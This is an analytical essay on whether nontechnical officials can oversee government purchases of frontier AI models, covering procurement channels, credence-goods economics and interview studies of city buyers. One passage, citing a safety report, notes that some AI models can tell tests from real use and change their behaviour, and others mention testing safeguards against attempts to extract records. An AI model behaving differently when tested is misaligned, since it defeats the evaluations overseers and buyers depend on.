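# Can nontechnical officials meaningfully oversee frontier AI procurement?

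## What do officials decide when a government buys a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies sell them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and one model can draft letters, write software, summarise case files and answer questions from the public. Governments buy access to these models much as businesses do. The model usually stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and staff use it through a chat window or other software that sends it their requests.

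The officials who buy frontier AI models for governments are contract specialists, programme managers and agency heads, mostly trained in other fields. Few of them could test an AI model or judge someone else's test. Yet vendors make safety claims to them about what a model will not do, how well its safeguards work, or how the company manages risk. Whether these officials can oversee what they buy depends first on which decisions they make, and those decisions are spread across several offices and sometimes a couple of years.

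Suppose a benefits agency wants an assistant to answer claimants' questions, such as which form to file or whether a part-time job will reduce a payment. Vendor A and Vendor B each offer one that runs on a frontier model. The assistant will handle names, incomes and medical details, and a wrong answer could cost a claimant a month's rent. The agency's contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign, change and end its contracts, has bought call-centre services and payroll software but never an AI model.

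### How a model gets into an agency

The slowest way to buy is to write a new contract. The agency sets out its requirements, invites offers and picks one. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study of 13 AI purchases at four agencies by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, includes one such case, in which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired a single vendor to build a system that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. A new contract lets the agency write its own terms on testing and data, but VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that at such a pace agencies are no longer buying innovation.

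Most civil servants who use a frontier model probably got it through a deal that somebody else negotiated. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, keeps catalogues of approved vendors with pre-agreed prices, and in April 2025 it launched a programme called OneGov to negotiate government-wide deals for software and AI. That August, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, and OpenAI, in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), offered its leading models to the whole executive branch for a year on those terms. The same subscription had cost $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

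Those introductory prices are now giving way to usage-based charges. In September 2026, GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, starting on 1 October, with half off the usual rates, no minimum order, and access for state, local and tribal governments too. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount, while agencies were contending with their dependence on promotional pricing (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has kept its nominal price of $0.47 per agency under a deal that now expires on 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA says its AI deals have widened access for about 3.5 million federal employees.

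If Vendors A and B both have OneGov deals, GSA has already settled the discount and the core terms, including its own AI clause. The benefits agency chooses whether to order and from whom. A one-dollar order also gives a busy official little reason to examine it closely, since small sums rarely attract scrutiny. When a vendor charges by use with no minimum, the agency can stop ordering at any time without a penalty. That strengthens its bargaining position in theory, but staff who have built their work around a tool will resist losing it.

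Some purchases fall outside the ordinary rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. GAO classes them as other transaction agreements, a form that Congress created partly to attract companies that do not normally sell to government. These agreements may lack the default protections of ordinary contracts, so contracting officials must decide for themselves which ones to include. GAO has found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. They also rely more on the judgement that a nontechnical official is least sure of.

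Finally, agencies can acquire AI they didn't ask for. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that no requirement called for. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), state agencies acquire AI both through dedicated purchases and when they renew broader technology contracts that now include AI features. Many also use cooperative agreements, in which one state runs the competition and others adopt the resulting contract. This saves effort, but every government that signs on also accepts any weakness in the terms.

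Federal rules for a frontier model depend on how it reaches an agency. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo on buying AI from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, exempts common commercial products with AI inside them. To decide whether a product qualifies, officials are to ask whether it is widely sold and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The memo would cover an AI assistant for claimants, but probably not the same model suggesting sentences in the agency's word processor.

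### Who decides what, and when

GAO divides a purchase into pre-award, award, and post-award phases. Decisions made before award determine most of what officials can do about safety later.

Before the contract is awarded, the programme office, here the unit that runs the benefits helpline, says what the assistant is for and what a good one would do. OMB requires agencies to convene a team from several disciplines, likely to include purchasing, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and law. The team draws up an initial list of risks and makes a first judgement on whether the use is "high-impact". OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the companion memo on using AI, calls a use high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Using AI to decide on benefits,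 or on someone's ability to apply for them, is presumed to be high-impact.

Officials must decide whether an assistant that only answers questions counts as a high-impact use. If the assistant wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify and she never applies, no caseworker will consider her case. The programme office could still argue that the use is not high-impact because the assistant only explains published rules and caseworkers decide every claim. For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk. If an official decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, they must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

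The contracting officer chooses the buying procedure and issues the solicitation, the document that invites offers. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's guide *Your role as a procurement officer*, procurement staff have the most power over the evaluation model, meaning how the agency will weigh one offer against another. They mainly advise the project and technology teams on the criteria themselves.

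At award, technical evaluators examine the offers. OMB tells agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable, and to consider building a test environment on government networks. The evaluators only recommend. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Responsibilities* section, part of the US government's purchasing rulebook, the agency head is formally responsible for the selection, and the contracting officer makes it unless the head appoints someone else. Whoever selects must assemble a team with suitable technical expertise and judge offers only on the factors in the solicitation. Suppose the solicitation for the benefits assistant lists accuracy, price and accessibility, and an evaluator then discovers that Vendor B's assistant reveals personal details under mild pressure. She has no obvious place to score the problem, because nobody anticipated it months earlier when the factors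 were chosen.

Officials have been rewriting the procurement rulebook since 2025, and GAO notes that most agencies now follow interim replacement text. The rewritten opening part, in a copy that the Department of Energy (2025) posted, delegates decisions to the lowest level that the law allows and gives individual contracting officers wide discretion over how and when to apply rules to a given contract.

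After the agency awards the contract, a security official must authorise the system before anyone uses it. This step comes from information-security law and mainly concerns whether the system protects the agency's data, and it does not establish that the assistant's answers are right. Every agency must also have a chief AI officer, a senior official whose job is both to "champion their agency's AI goals" and to run the process for controlling high-impact uses. Only this officer may waive a required safeguard, after finding in writing that compliance would raise risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Neither OMB memo gives the chief AI officer an express veto over a purchase.

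The agency head appoints the chief AI officer but is unlikely to sign off on the assistant's risks. OMB wants trained officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept risk. In a 2025 fact sheet, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, the White House promised to hold AI to the existing IT accountability process without new layers of approval. At the benefits agency, a programme manager may well be the one who signs off.

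The contracting officer's authority lasts for the life of the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Authority* (2026) section, contracting officers may enter into, administer or terminate contracts, within the limits of their written appointment. They need that authority because vendors change models often. OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring notice of new AI features and encourages them to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, but it mandates neither. Without such a term in the benefits agency's contract, the vendor may be using a different model to answer claimants in March from the one evaluators tested in October.

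### What vendors claim about safety

Vendors A and B will both offer assurances about their models. Some are about what the model can do. Vendor A might state that its model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon. This is relevant to a benefits agency because the model is general-purpose, so claimants can ask the assistant about anything. Other assurances are about how well safeguards hold, for example that the assistant withstands 99 in 100 attempts to trick it into revealing another person's records.

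Once the assistant can act as well as talk, its behaviour without supervision matters too. Vendor B might promise that its assistant will never change a claimant's record without a caseworker's approval, even when working through a queue overnight. Claims about security and data handling are more familiar from older software. A typical one is that the vendor will not train its next model on claimants' messages. A company can also make claims about itself, such as that a safety committee reviews every new model against written risk limits before release.

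Officials' existing tools work better for some of these claims than for others. OMB requires agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent, so the contracting officer can make the vendor's promise about data an enforceable contract term. For claims about performance, the agency can run its own tests, using data that it must define itself and that the vendor should not see. If the model is closed, as frontier models usually are, the agency can submit questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and receive results. These methods work tolerably for accuracy and some safeguards. OMB's purchasing memo contains no requirement specific to dangerous capabilities or a developer's internal risk process, so the benefits agency has only the vendor's word on those unless someone thinks to ask for more.

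### When oversight is meaningful

Oversight is meaningful, and more than a signature on a form, when the official gets relevant evidence, understands what it implies, has the authority to refuse or stop the purchase, and sometimes uses it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. GAO's cases come close to showing this for each condition, though real purchases don't fit definitions neatly and only four of the 13 systems used generative AI.

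The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought the system through an existing contract that limited the AI terms it could include, so it could not require the vendor to test the system after award. Officials knew what testing they wanted, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that they could not have dropped the tool, but they had no test results on which to base that decision.

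The benefits agency could have the opposite problem, with many test results from each vendor but nobody who can tell whether the results are any good. Officials on a VA project to automate parts of benefits claims had a similar problem. They had offers to compare and the power to choose between them, but they struggled to write effective selection criteria because they lacked technical expertise.

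Officials need contractual authority as well as technical knowledge, because an official who spots a fault can do little but complain if the contract gives them no hold over the vendor. Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in satellite and aerial imagery, appears to have enough expertise, since its officials describe teams of computer scientists, software engineers and testers. But the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the technology quickly, and the officials found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables that the contracts did not spell out. They have since begun adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

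The last condition is easy to overlook because an agency can meet the other three and still approve everything. FEMA also used AI to assess building damage from aerial images. Its staff knew that the model had difficulty telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of it, and FEMA continued with that vendor for another 12 months. This may have been sensible, since a flawed model can still be better than a slow manual survey after a hurricane. The Department of Homeland Security has since retired the system. One renewal proves little, but if an agency never refuses over many purchases, its power to refuse probably does not influence what vendors offer.

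Agencies sometimes reject AI systems. The Army turned down AI targeting software for its new combat vehicles that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees. VA retired its suicide-prevention system in January 2023, before it reached full use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Cost was a major factor in both decisions, and an official can judge that $500 million a year is too much without training in AI. GAO was not looking for refusals on safety grounds, so their absence from its 13 cases is weak evidence that they don't happen. Still, a contracting officer who wanted to reject Vendor B because its safeguards seemed unconvincing would find no precedent in those cases.

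## Why can't a buyer simply check what the vendor says?

The benefits agency can check some of what Vendors A and B tell it. An evaluator can try each assistant with a screen reader and compare the two prices. Safety claims are harder to check, partly because officials lack training, but also because even an expert buyer could never tell whether some of them are true by using the product.

### Goods a buyer can and cannot judge

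Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, because shoppers can inspect them before paying, and wine as an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Repairs are the typical case. A car's owner can tell that it runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or a cheap adjustment.

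Sellers of credence goods can do too little, do too much, or charge for work they never did. In an earlier survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is what one would expect if surgeons oversell to patients who can't challenge their advice, though doctors' families may also be healthier. An AI vendor could likewise sell the benefits agency a monitoring package it doesn't need or, more worryingly, supply weak safeguards and describe them reassuringly.

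Some claims about the assistant are easier to check than others. Accuracy is mostly an experience good, because supervisors can judge it after purchase from transcripts and complaints, although claimants who never learn that an answer was wrong won't complain. Vendor A claims that its assistant withstands 99 in 100 attempts to extract another person's record. This claim could be a search good if the agency pays people to attack the assistant before signing. Without such a test, it is closer to a credence good, because few claimants will try to trick the assistant and those who succeed have no reason to report it.

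Vendor B's promise that its assistant will never change a record without approval slowly becomes easier to judge with use. If the agency logs every change and finds no breach in 300 nights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one night in 100, by a statistical rule of thumb. The count has to start again whenever the vendor changes the model.

The remaining claims are credence goods, meaning the agency cannot verify them even by using the product. The assistant's answers would not show whether the vendor had trained its next model on claimants' messages. Using the assistant would not reveal whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and if the model did help someone make one, the harm would probably occur far from the helpline. The agency also cannot see whether the vendor's safety committee reviews each model, though a visitor with access to the minutes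 could find out in an afternoon.

According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, a market for credence goods can keep sellers honest without outside intervention under certain conditions. An important one is that the customer can verify what the seller did, or that the seller is liable when a cheap treatment fails. A driver can verify a repair by asking the mechanic to leave the old part in the boot, but the agency has nothing comparable to inspect when a vendor describes its safety committee. Liability helps when somebody notices the failure and can trace it to the vendor, which is plausible if the vendor's system leaks a record but much less so if it helps a would-be poisoner.

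### Do careless vendors drive out careful ones?

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the best-known account of what happens when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose, for example, that half the vendors offering benefits assistants are careful and half are careless. A careful vendor's assistant is worth 100 to the agency and costs 80 to supply, while a careless vendor's is worth 40 and costs 30. If the agency could tell them apart, it could strike a deal with either, but the careful vendor's assistant would be the better buy because it creates 20 of value beyond its cost, compared with 10 for the careless vendor's.

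The agency can't tell careful vendors from careless ones, so an assistant chosen at random is worth 70 to it, the average of 100 and 40, and it will offer at most 70. A careful vendor would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so it leaves. Once the agency realises that only careless vendors would accept 70, it offers at most 40 and ends up with a careless vendor's assistant or none at all. It never makes a deal with a careful vendor, even though a price of 90 would have left both sides better off. If at least two-thirds of the vendors were careful, the average assistant would be worth 80 or more and the careful vendors could stay.

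Akerlof's model fits frontier AI poorly. His buyers judge a car by the average quality of what is on sale because they know nothing about the individual seller. But frontier models come from a small number of firms, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, and GSA has repeatedly made deals with the same few. Akerlof also listed brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem, since a disappointed customer can stop buying from the company. Agencies' doubts about quality did not set the price when they paid a dollar or less for a year's access, and careful vendors do not seem to be leaving the market.

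The more likely harm is that vendors stay and spend too little on safety. A company's reputation suffers only from problems its customers eventually notice, so a vendor with fast, fluent and reliable software can cut its tests for rare failures and keep its good name. In the worked example, a careful vendor spends 50 more than a careless one and gives the agency 60 more in value, but both receive the same price of 70. A company that wants to keep a government customer would be tempted to cut its costs from 80 towards 30.

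Akerlof also saw that when buyers judge by average quality, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group and little to the seller that paid for it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Mengesha, 2026) similarly argues that companies invest too little in preparing to respond to AI failures because a few bear the costs while the benefits spread widely. AI companies have other reasons to spend on safety, including regulators, lawsuits and the convictions of their own staff, but the agency can't tell from its own dealings with a vendor how strong those reasons are.

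### Hidden knowledge and shared ignorance

The lemons argument assumes that the vendor knows how good its product is. Often the vendor does know but doesn't tell the buyer. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and heard several accounts of vendors who did not report basic information about their AI systems unless asked.

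Sometimes a buyer can't check what a vendor says because nobody knows the answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a Princeton economist's paper for a central bankers' conference, explains that engineers can record everything a neural network does as it produces an answer and still often cannot say accurately why it gave that answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems on which scientists have no consensus from those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. A buyer can press a vendor to do what experts already agree on, but the vendor can't provide answers that scientists don't have.

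A market can fail because sellers know more than buyers, even when it would work if both were equally ignorant. In Akerlof's used-car model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value any car at one and a half times its worth to its owner. At a given price, only owners who value their cars below that price will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth half the price to its owner and three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys. If owners know no more than buyers about individual cars, the good cars stay on sale and trade resumes.

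So a purchase can go ahead even when the buyer and vendor are equally ignorant. Vendor B and the benefits agency could agree on a price based on the same hopeful guess about how the assistant will behave overnight, without either cheating the other. If the guess was wrong, the claimants, who had no part in it, would live with the result.

Ezell and Bucknall argue in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that AI companies may have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort information about risk, and they draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. A company that precludes information avoids finding out about a risk, so it really doesn't know, even though it could have learned by running a test.

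Disclosure addresses hidden knowledge, the things a vendor knows and a buyer doesn't. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* compares AI with the US securities market, where the law makes companies publish material risks, and argues that such disclosures turn a company's private knowledge into facts outsiders can verify. There is some experimental support for this. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people do tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and let them hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who could see each system's accuracy avoided the poor ones at high rates, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems.

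Even when Erlei and colleagues also revealed the quality of each system's data, participants handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They were acting as consumers, and officials might behave differently, but an agency could plausibly make the same mistake and reject a good system.

Disclosure helps much less when the vendor does not know the answer either. Suppose Vendor A has attacked its own assistant 1,000 times, obtained somebody's record in 80 of those attempts, and told no one. A direct question, with a penalty for lying, would probably bring this out. But Vendor B may honestly not know what its assistant will do with a kind of case that no tester has imagined. Asking Vendor B for more documents will get the agency either an admission of ignorance, which is worth having, or a figure more precise than the evidence supports. It would be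 more useful for the official to let the assistant draft changes without giving it permission to write to the database. Its overnight behaviour would then matter much less.

Insurers, who price risk for a living, have a similar difficulty. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI underwriting as guesswork and recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Verifiers would help where insurers are guessing at things vendors know, but they would help less with things vendors don't know either until research catches up.

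### How a novice can choose between experts

An official who can't assess the evidence has to rely on people who can, and they may disagree. Suppose Vendor A's head of security tells the contracting officer that only A's assistant reliably protects claimants' records, and Vendor B's head of security replies that A tested its assistant against weak attacks. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert, and he listed five sources of evidence the novice might use.

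She can listen to the experts argue. Much of what they say will be esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice can't check. But she may notice that B's expert answers every objection while A's never answers the point about feeble attacks, which is some evidence that B's expert knows more. She should discount fluency, because companies can hire for it and coach it. The contracting officer would have to arrange this exchange, since separate written offers don't let the experts respond to each other.

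A buyer can count how many experts agree, but their agreement helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose she thinks Vendor A's safeguards are equally likely to be sound or unsound, and they are approved by a reviewer who approves 80% of sound safeguards and 40% of unsound ones. Her confidence that they are sound should rise from one-half to two-thirds. If a second reviewer of the same quality runs separate tests and also approves, it should rise to four-fifths. If the second reviewer only read the first one's report and endorsed it, as he would have done whether or not it was right, her confidence should stay at two-thirds. So if Vendor A mentions that eleven other agencies use its assistant, she should ask how many of them tested it. If all eleven ordered it from the GSA catalogue just because it was listed there, she learns almost nothing from their orders.

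Credentials are also a form of agreement, in Goldman's view, because whoever awards one vouches for the holder's knowledge. A certificate is therefore only as good as the certifier's knowledge of the subject. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most AI risk-management standards predate frontier models and deal with narrower systems. If Vendor A holds a certificate under such a standard, the contracting officer learns that A keeps orderly records and manages some risks, which is a good sign, but she learns little about whether claimants can trick the assistant.

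Interests are easier for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of cases, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of their better drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that they distorted the results, but a reader would be unwise to treat the two groups alike. At the benefits agency, interests give her no reason to trust A over B, as both want the contract. They do give her reason to prefer an outside tester to either of them, provided the vendor isn't paying for the test, and to take it seriously when a vendor admits a weakness that could lose it the sale.

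Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Only an astronomer can check the forecast now, but anyone in the city that day will see whether it was right. A novice who has seen an expert get many such predictions right has good grounds to trust the next one. The contracting officer can ask Vendor A's earlier customers whether the assistant was as accurate as promised, and whether A told them promptly when something went wrong.

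Track records are weakest as evidence for credence claims, where the buyer most needs help. Ordinary people may never be able to see whether a model could have helped somebody make a weapon. A vendor may also have earned its good record with a model it has since replaced. Its honesty towards customers probably carries over to new models better than technical performance does.

### Aircraft, medicines and the sceptic

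A sceptic could conclude from all this that officials without technical training can't oversee these purchases at all. The argument runs as follows.

1. An official oversees a purchase meaningfully only if she has good reason to accept or reject the vendor's safety claims.
2. She can get good reason only by assessing the evidence herself or by having grounds to trust someone who can.
3. She cannot assess the evidence herself, because she lacks the training.
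4. She has no grounds to trust one expert over another, because telling a real expert from a plausible one takes the same training.
5. So she cannot oversee the purchase meaningfully.

The third premise is close to true for most contracting officers, so the fourth is the one to dispute. It resembles a view that Goldman attributes to the philosopher John Hardwig, that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, although Hardwig still thought people could gain knowledge that way. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons can still have her own reasons to think they are good, such as the expert's long run of correct predictions. He called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and the trial of his five sources at the benefits agency supports it.

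The first premise is also too strong. An official needs no training in machine learning to notice that a vendor has offered nothing to support a claim, and she can reject the claim for that reason. This ability helps her less when the vendor supplies many figures.

The most common reply to sceptics is that governments already buy things their officials can't test. The official who orders vaccines for a health service has never run a clinical trial, and the one who signs for a transport aircraft couldn't check the wing. Few people think this makes their oversight meaningless. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) makes the same comparison but adds that a society could hardly keep its medicines, aircraft or nuclear plants safe without reliable information about them.

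For medicines and aircraft, institutions produce that information. Drug regulators examine trial results before a company may sell a medicine and collect reports of side effects afterwards. Aviation authorities certify designs, and crash investigators publish their findings. These institutions supply much of what Goldman's novice needs, because the regulator's scientists are experts who don't profit from the sale and published crash reports add to a public track record. Their work makes the vaccine buyer's trust reasonable, even though she may know little about it.

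Overseeing a vendor has to include checking its claims. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes how the Pentagon at first let its suppliers declare that their own cybersecurity met its rules. In 2019, auditors looked at nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. The Pentagon then introduced three levels of confidence, with self-assessment at the bottom, a review of the supplier's plans and an interview in the middle, and an on-site check at the top. The suppliers' failings had been hidden from the Pentagon, but experts agreed on what good security required, so an auditor with access could determine whether a company had it.

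Some of what an official wants to know about a frontier model, such as whether the safety committee meets and where the claimants' messages go, is easier to check than the model's behaviour. Nobody fully understands how the model works, but that is only part of the difficulty. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. Trials can establish that a drug is safe enough without such an explanation because a pill acts the same way in the trial as it will at home. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some AI models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The benefits agency's vendor may also be free to change the model under the same contract, whereas a drug company that wants to sell a different molecule must go back to the regulator.

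## How well do officials judge AI vendors now?

Goldman showed that a novice can, in principle, have good reasons to trust one expert over another. There is little direct evidence on whether working officials find and use such reasons. Most of it comes from interviews with city staff, a federal audit and a study of checklists, in which officials described their own difficulties. Economists have measured ordinary purchasing far better, but they studied late deliveries and overpriced supplies rather than safety claims.

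### Knowing what to ask

The fullest account comes from Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they asked people to walk through an AI purchase in their city and explain what made it hard. They checked some answers against the cities' procurement handbooks and contract templates. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments and only about three worked in purchasing, so as a group they probably knew more about technology than the average contracting officer.

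Even so, many of them felt unprepared. Staff in cities without AI standards were often unsure what to ask vendors. "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI", said one procurement specialist, who thought she wasn't doing her job if she couldn't protect the city from those risks. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up, and didn't discuss wrong answers with the vendor. At the benefits agency, wrong answers would be the first thing to ask about. Sales representatives supplied some of the missing information, and their demonstrations shaped what staff believed AI could do.

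The cities' usual procedures did not lead officials to ask better questions. For one IT purchase, ten evaluators each gave every vendor a score from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. IT reviewers typically checked that a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems, and assumed it worked as intended. That assumption is fair for payroll software, but an AI assistant could pass all three checks and still give a claimant the wrong deadline. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use any system behind a vendor's paywall. Once harms appeared, three interviewees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

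Staff were more confident about costs. Several described turning down an AI system because it was too expensive, as the Army did with its targeting software.

### Making sense of the answers

Cities that asked vendors good questions still had to interpret the answers. Jennifer, the pseudonym of a privacy manager in a large city, said her department might ask a vendor "what is your R-squared value?" without knowing whether the figure it got back was any good. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 for all. What counts as a good value depends on the purpose. A model that accounts for 30% of the variation in how long people stay on benefits might be impressive, but the same figure would make a model of their payments useless, because payments follow from published rules. Jennifer wanted someone to tell her what levels of accuracy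 and error were acceptable, but the groups that write guidance for cities deliberately leave that to each city.

Comparing vendors was no easier, because each reported results on its own private data. If Vendor A reports 95% accuracy and Vendor B reports 88%, the benefits agency can't tell whether A has the better assistant or B tested on harder questions. Some of Johnson's interviewees wanted an outside body to certify products for them.

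Officials also have little time to work through such results. In interviews for *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a plain-language format for reporting AI tests, every policy interviewee raised the need for clear takeaways. The format reduces scoring details to one sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher". Participants mostly liked it, and one called the time it saved "huge". But from that sentence Jennifer would learn only that higher is better, not how high a score to require.

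Officials had these difficulties before ChatGPT appeared. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 state and federal officials in early 2022. Eight said that one of the biggest problems was AI that didn't suit the task, because buyers had not defined the task properly. Officials often copied their lists of desired features from vendors' descriptions. A former GSA employee estimated that, nine times out of ten, offices lacked the data and tools to evaluate AI.

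That last figure is one person's impression, and Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, paid for the work. Most of the interviewees knew technology well, and Autio and colleagues would have liked to hear from officials who didn't. Even among this group, those most confident in their understanding saw AI as no riskier than other technology. Some looked more closely at purchases proposed by less knowledgeable colleagues, because they thought those colleagues might expect too much of AI. If they were right, the officials who most need help are the least likely to ask for it, and interviews about difficulties will tend to miss them.

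British sources report similar needs. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, draws on its own research and other work in its guide *Responsibly buying AI*. It concludes that staff who buy AI need more support to question companies properly about their products. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* describes a workshop on buying AI for the National Health Service, where participants suggested bringing in outside expertise and involving procurement teams earlier.

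### When a vendor calls the answer a secret

Vendors often refused to answer questions. Several of Johnson's interviewees had asked how accurate a system was for different demographic groups, or whether the vendor would train its models on city data, and got no answer. Vendors commonly claimed that the information was their intellectual property. They gave this reason for withholding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a company has a real interest in protecting, but also for not answering basic items on a city's questionnaire.

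A vendor told one IT director, whom the researchers call Rebecca, that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Her city's policy classed that as an unacceptable answer, so she decided not to buy.

Rebecca could make this decision without judging the model. Her city already required vendors to describe their model's performance, and she only had to notice that this one hadn't. The rule replaced a technical judgement, which most officials can't make, with a simple factual one. It worked because the city had also made AI review compulsory and she had the authority to say no. Reviewers in some other cities lacked that authority, and purchases went ahead even though vendors had fallen short.

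A rule like this catches a vendor that won't answer, but not one that answers badly. Once vendors learn that answering "proprietary" loses them the sale, a careless one can offer an accuracy figure from a test it designed itself, which puts the official in Jennifer's position. The official is still better off than before, because she can show the figure to an expert.

Some vendors were open about their technology's limits without being pressured. One vendor of autonomous drones told a city about the conditions in which its technology was less accurate, and the city wrote its usage policy to avoid those conditions. The city's staff could benefit from this without assessing the technology themselves, but they had to trust that the vendor had listed every such condition.

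Officials can sometimes evaluate a system themselves after buying it. The vendor of a gunshot detection system gave one city neither performance results nor advice on how to obtain them, so an IT analyst and her colleagues devised their own measures. Four of the 19 interviewees had evaluated systems in this way, while seven thought monitoring was the vendor's job.

### Purchases that nobody reviews

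Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a competition between vendors, so the officials best able to judge a product may never hear about the purchase. Staff sign up for free services, pay for cheap ones with a government purchasing card, accept donations, or adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated. This conclusion comes from interviews, not a count of purchases, but no interviewee's job depended on saying it, and the handbooks confirmed that spending thresholds let small purchases through without a competition.

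The thresholds exist because officials can't examine everything, and a procurement director explained that they use price to sort projects by risk. That makes sense for office furniture and building work, where expensive mistakes usually involve expensive contracts, but much less sense for AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that put residents' information at risk, because the company might use the recordings to improve its models. Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans.

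*AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) reports similar stories from officials in governments that had regulated their own use of AI for longer. One city hired a vendor to film parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood and analyse the footage with AI. Because the study covered a single square, it cost too little to require the full purchasing process. Elsewhere, an agency bought software to manage welfare cases without expecting it to contain AI, but the software used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw claims. Officials had answered the question about AI at the start and the process did not return to it, so nobody triggered the AI checks.

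Cities can close some of these gaps cheaply. An IT manager in Johnson's study described a rule that sent anything involving a company, including donations, through central review. Another city built its AI review into the online purchasing system that staff already used, so reviewers were fairly sure of seeing every AI product. In cities that let departments buy on their own, an IT leader might learn about a system only after somebody had installed it. Interviews about how officials judge vendors leave out most purchases in those cities, because a single employee made them by clicking "accept".

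Johnson and colleagues recruited their seven cities through professional contacts and introductions, and the sample leans towards large cities. Smaller cities felt less prepared, so the typical American local government is probably less prepared than these seven. The interviews covered any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, most of which are simpler than frontier models. City staff may have learned a good deal since mid-2024, but vendors have released many new products for them to judge.

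### Federal agencies short of experts

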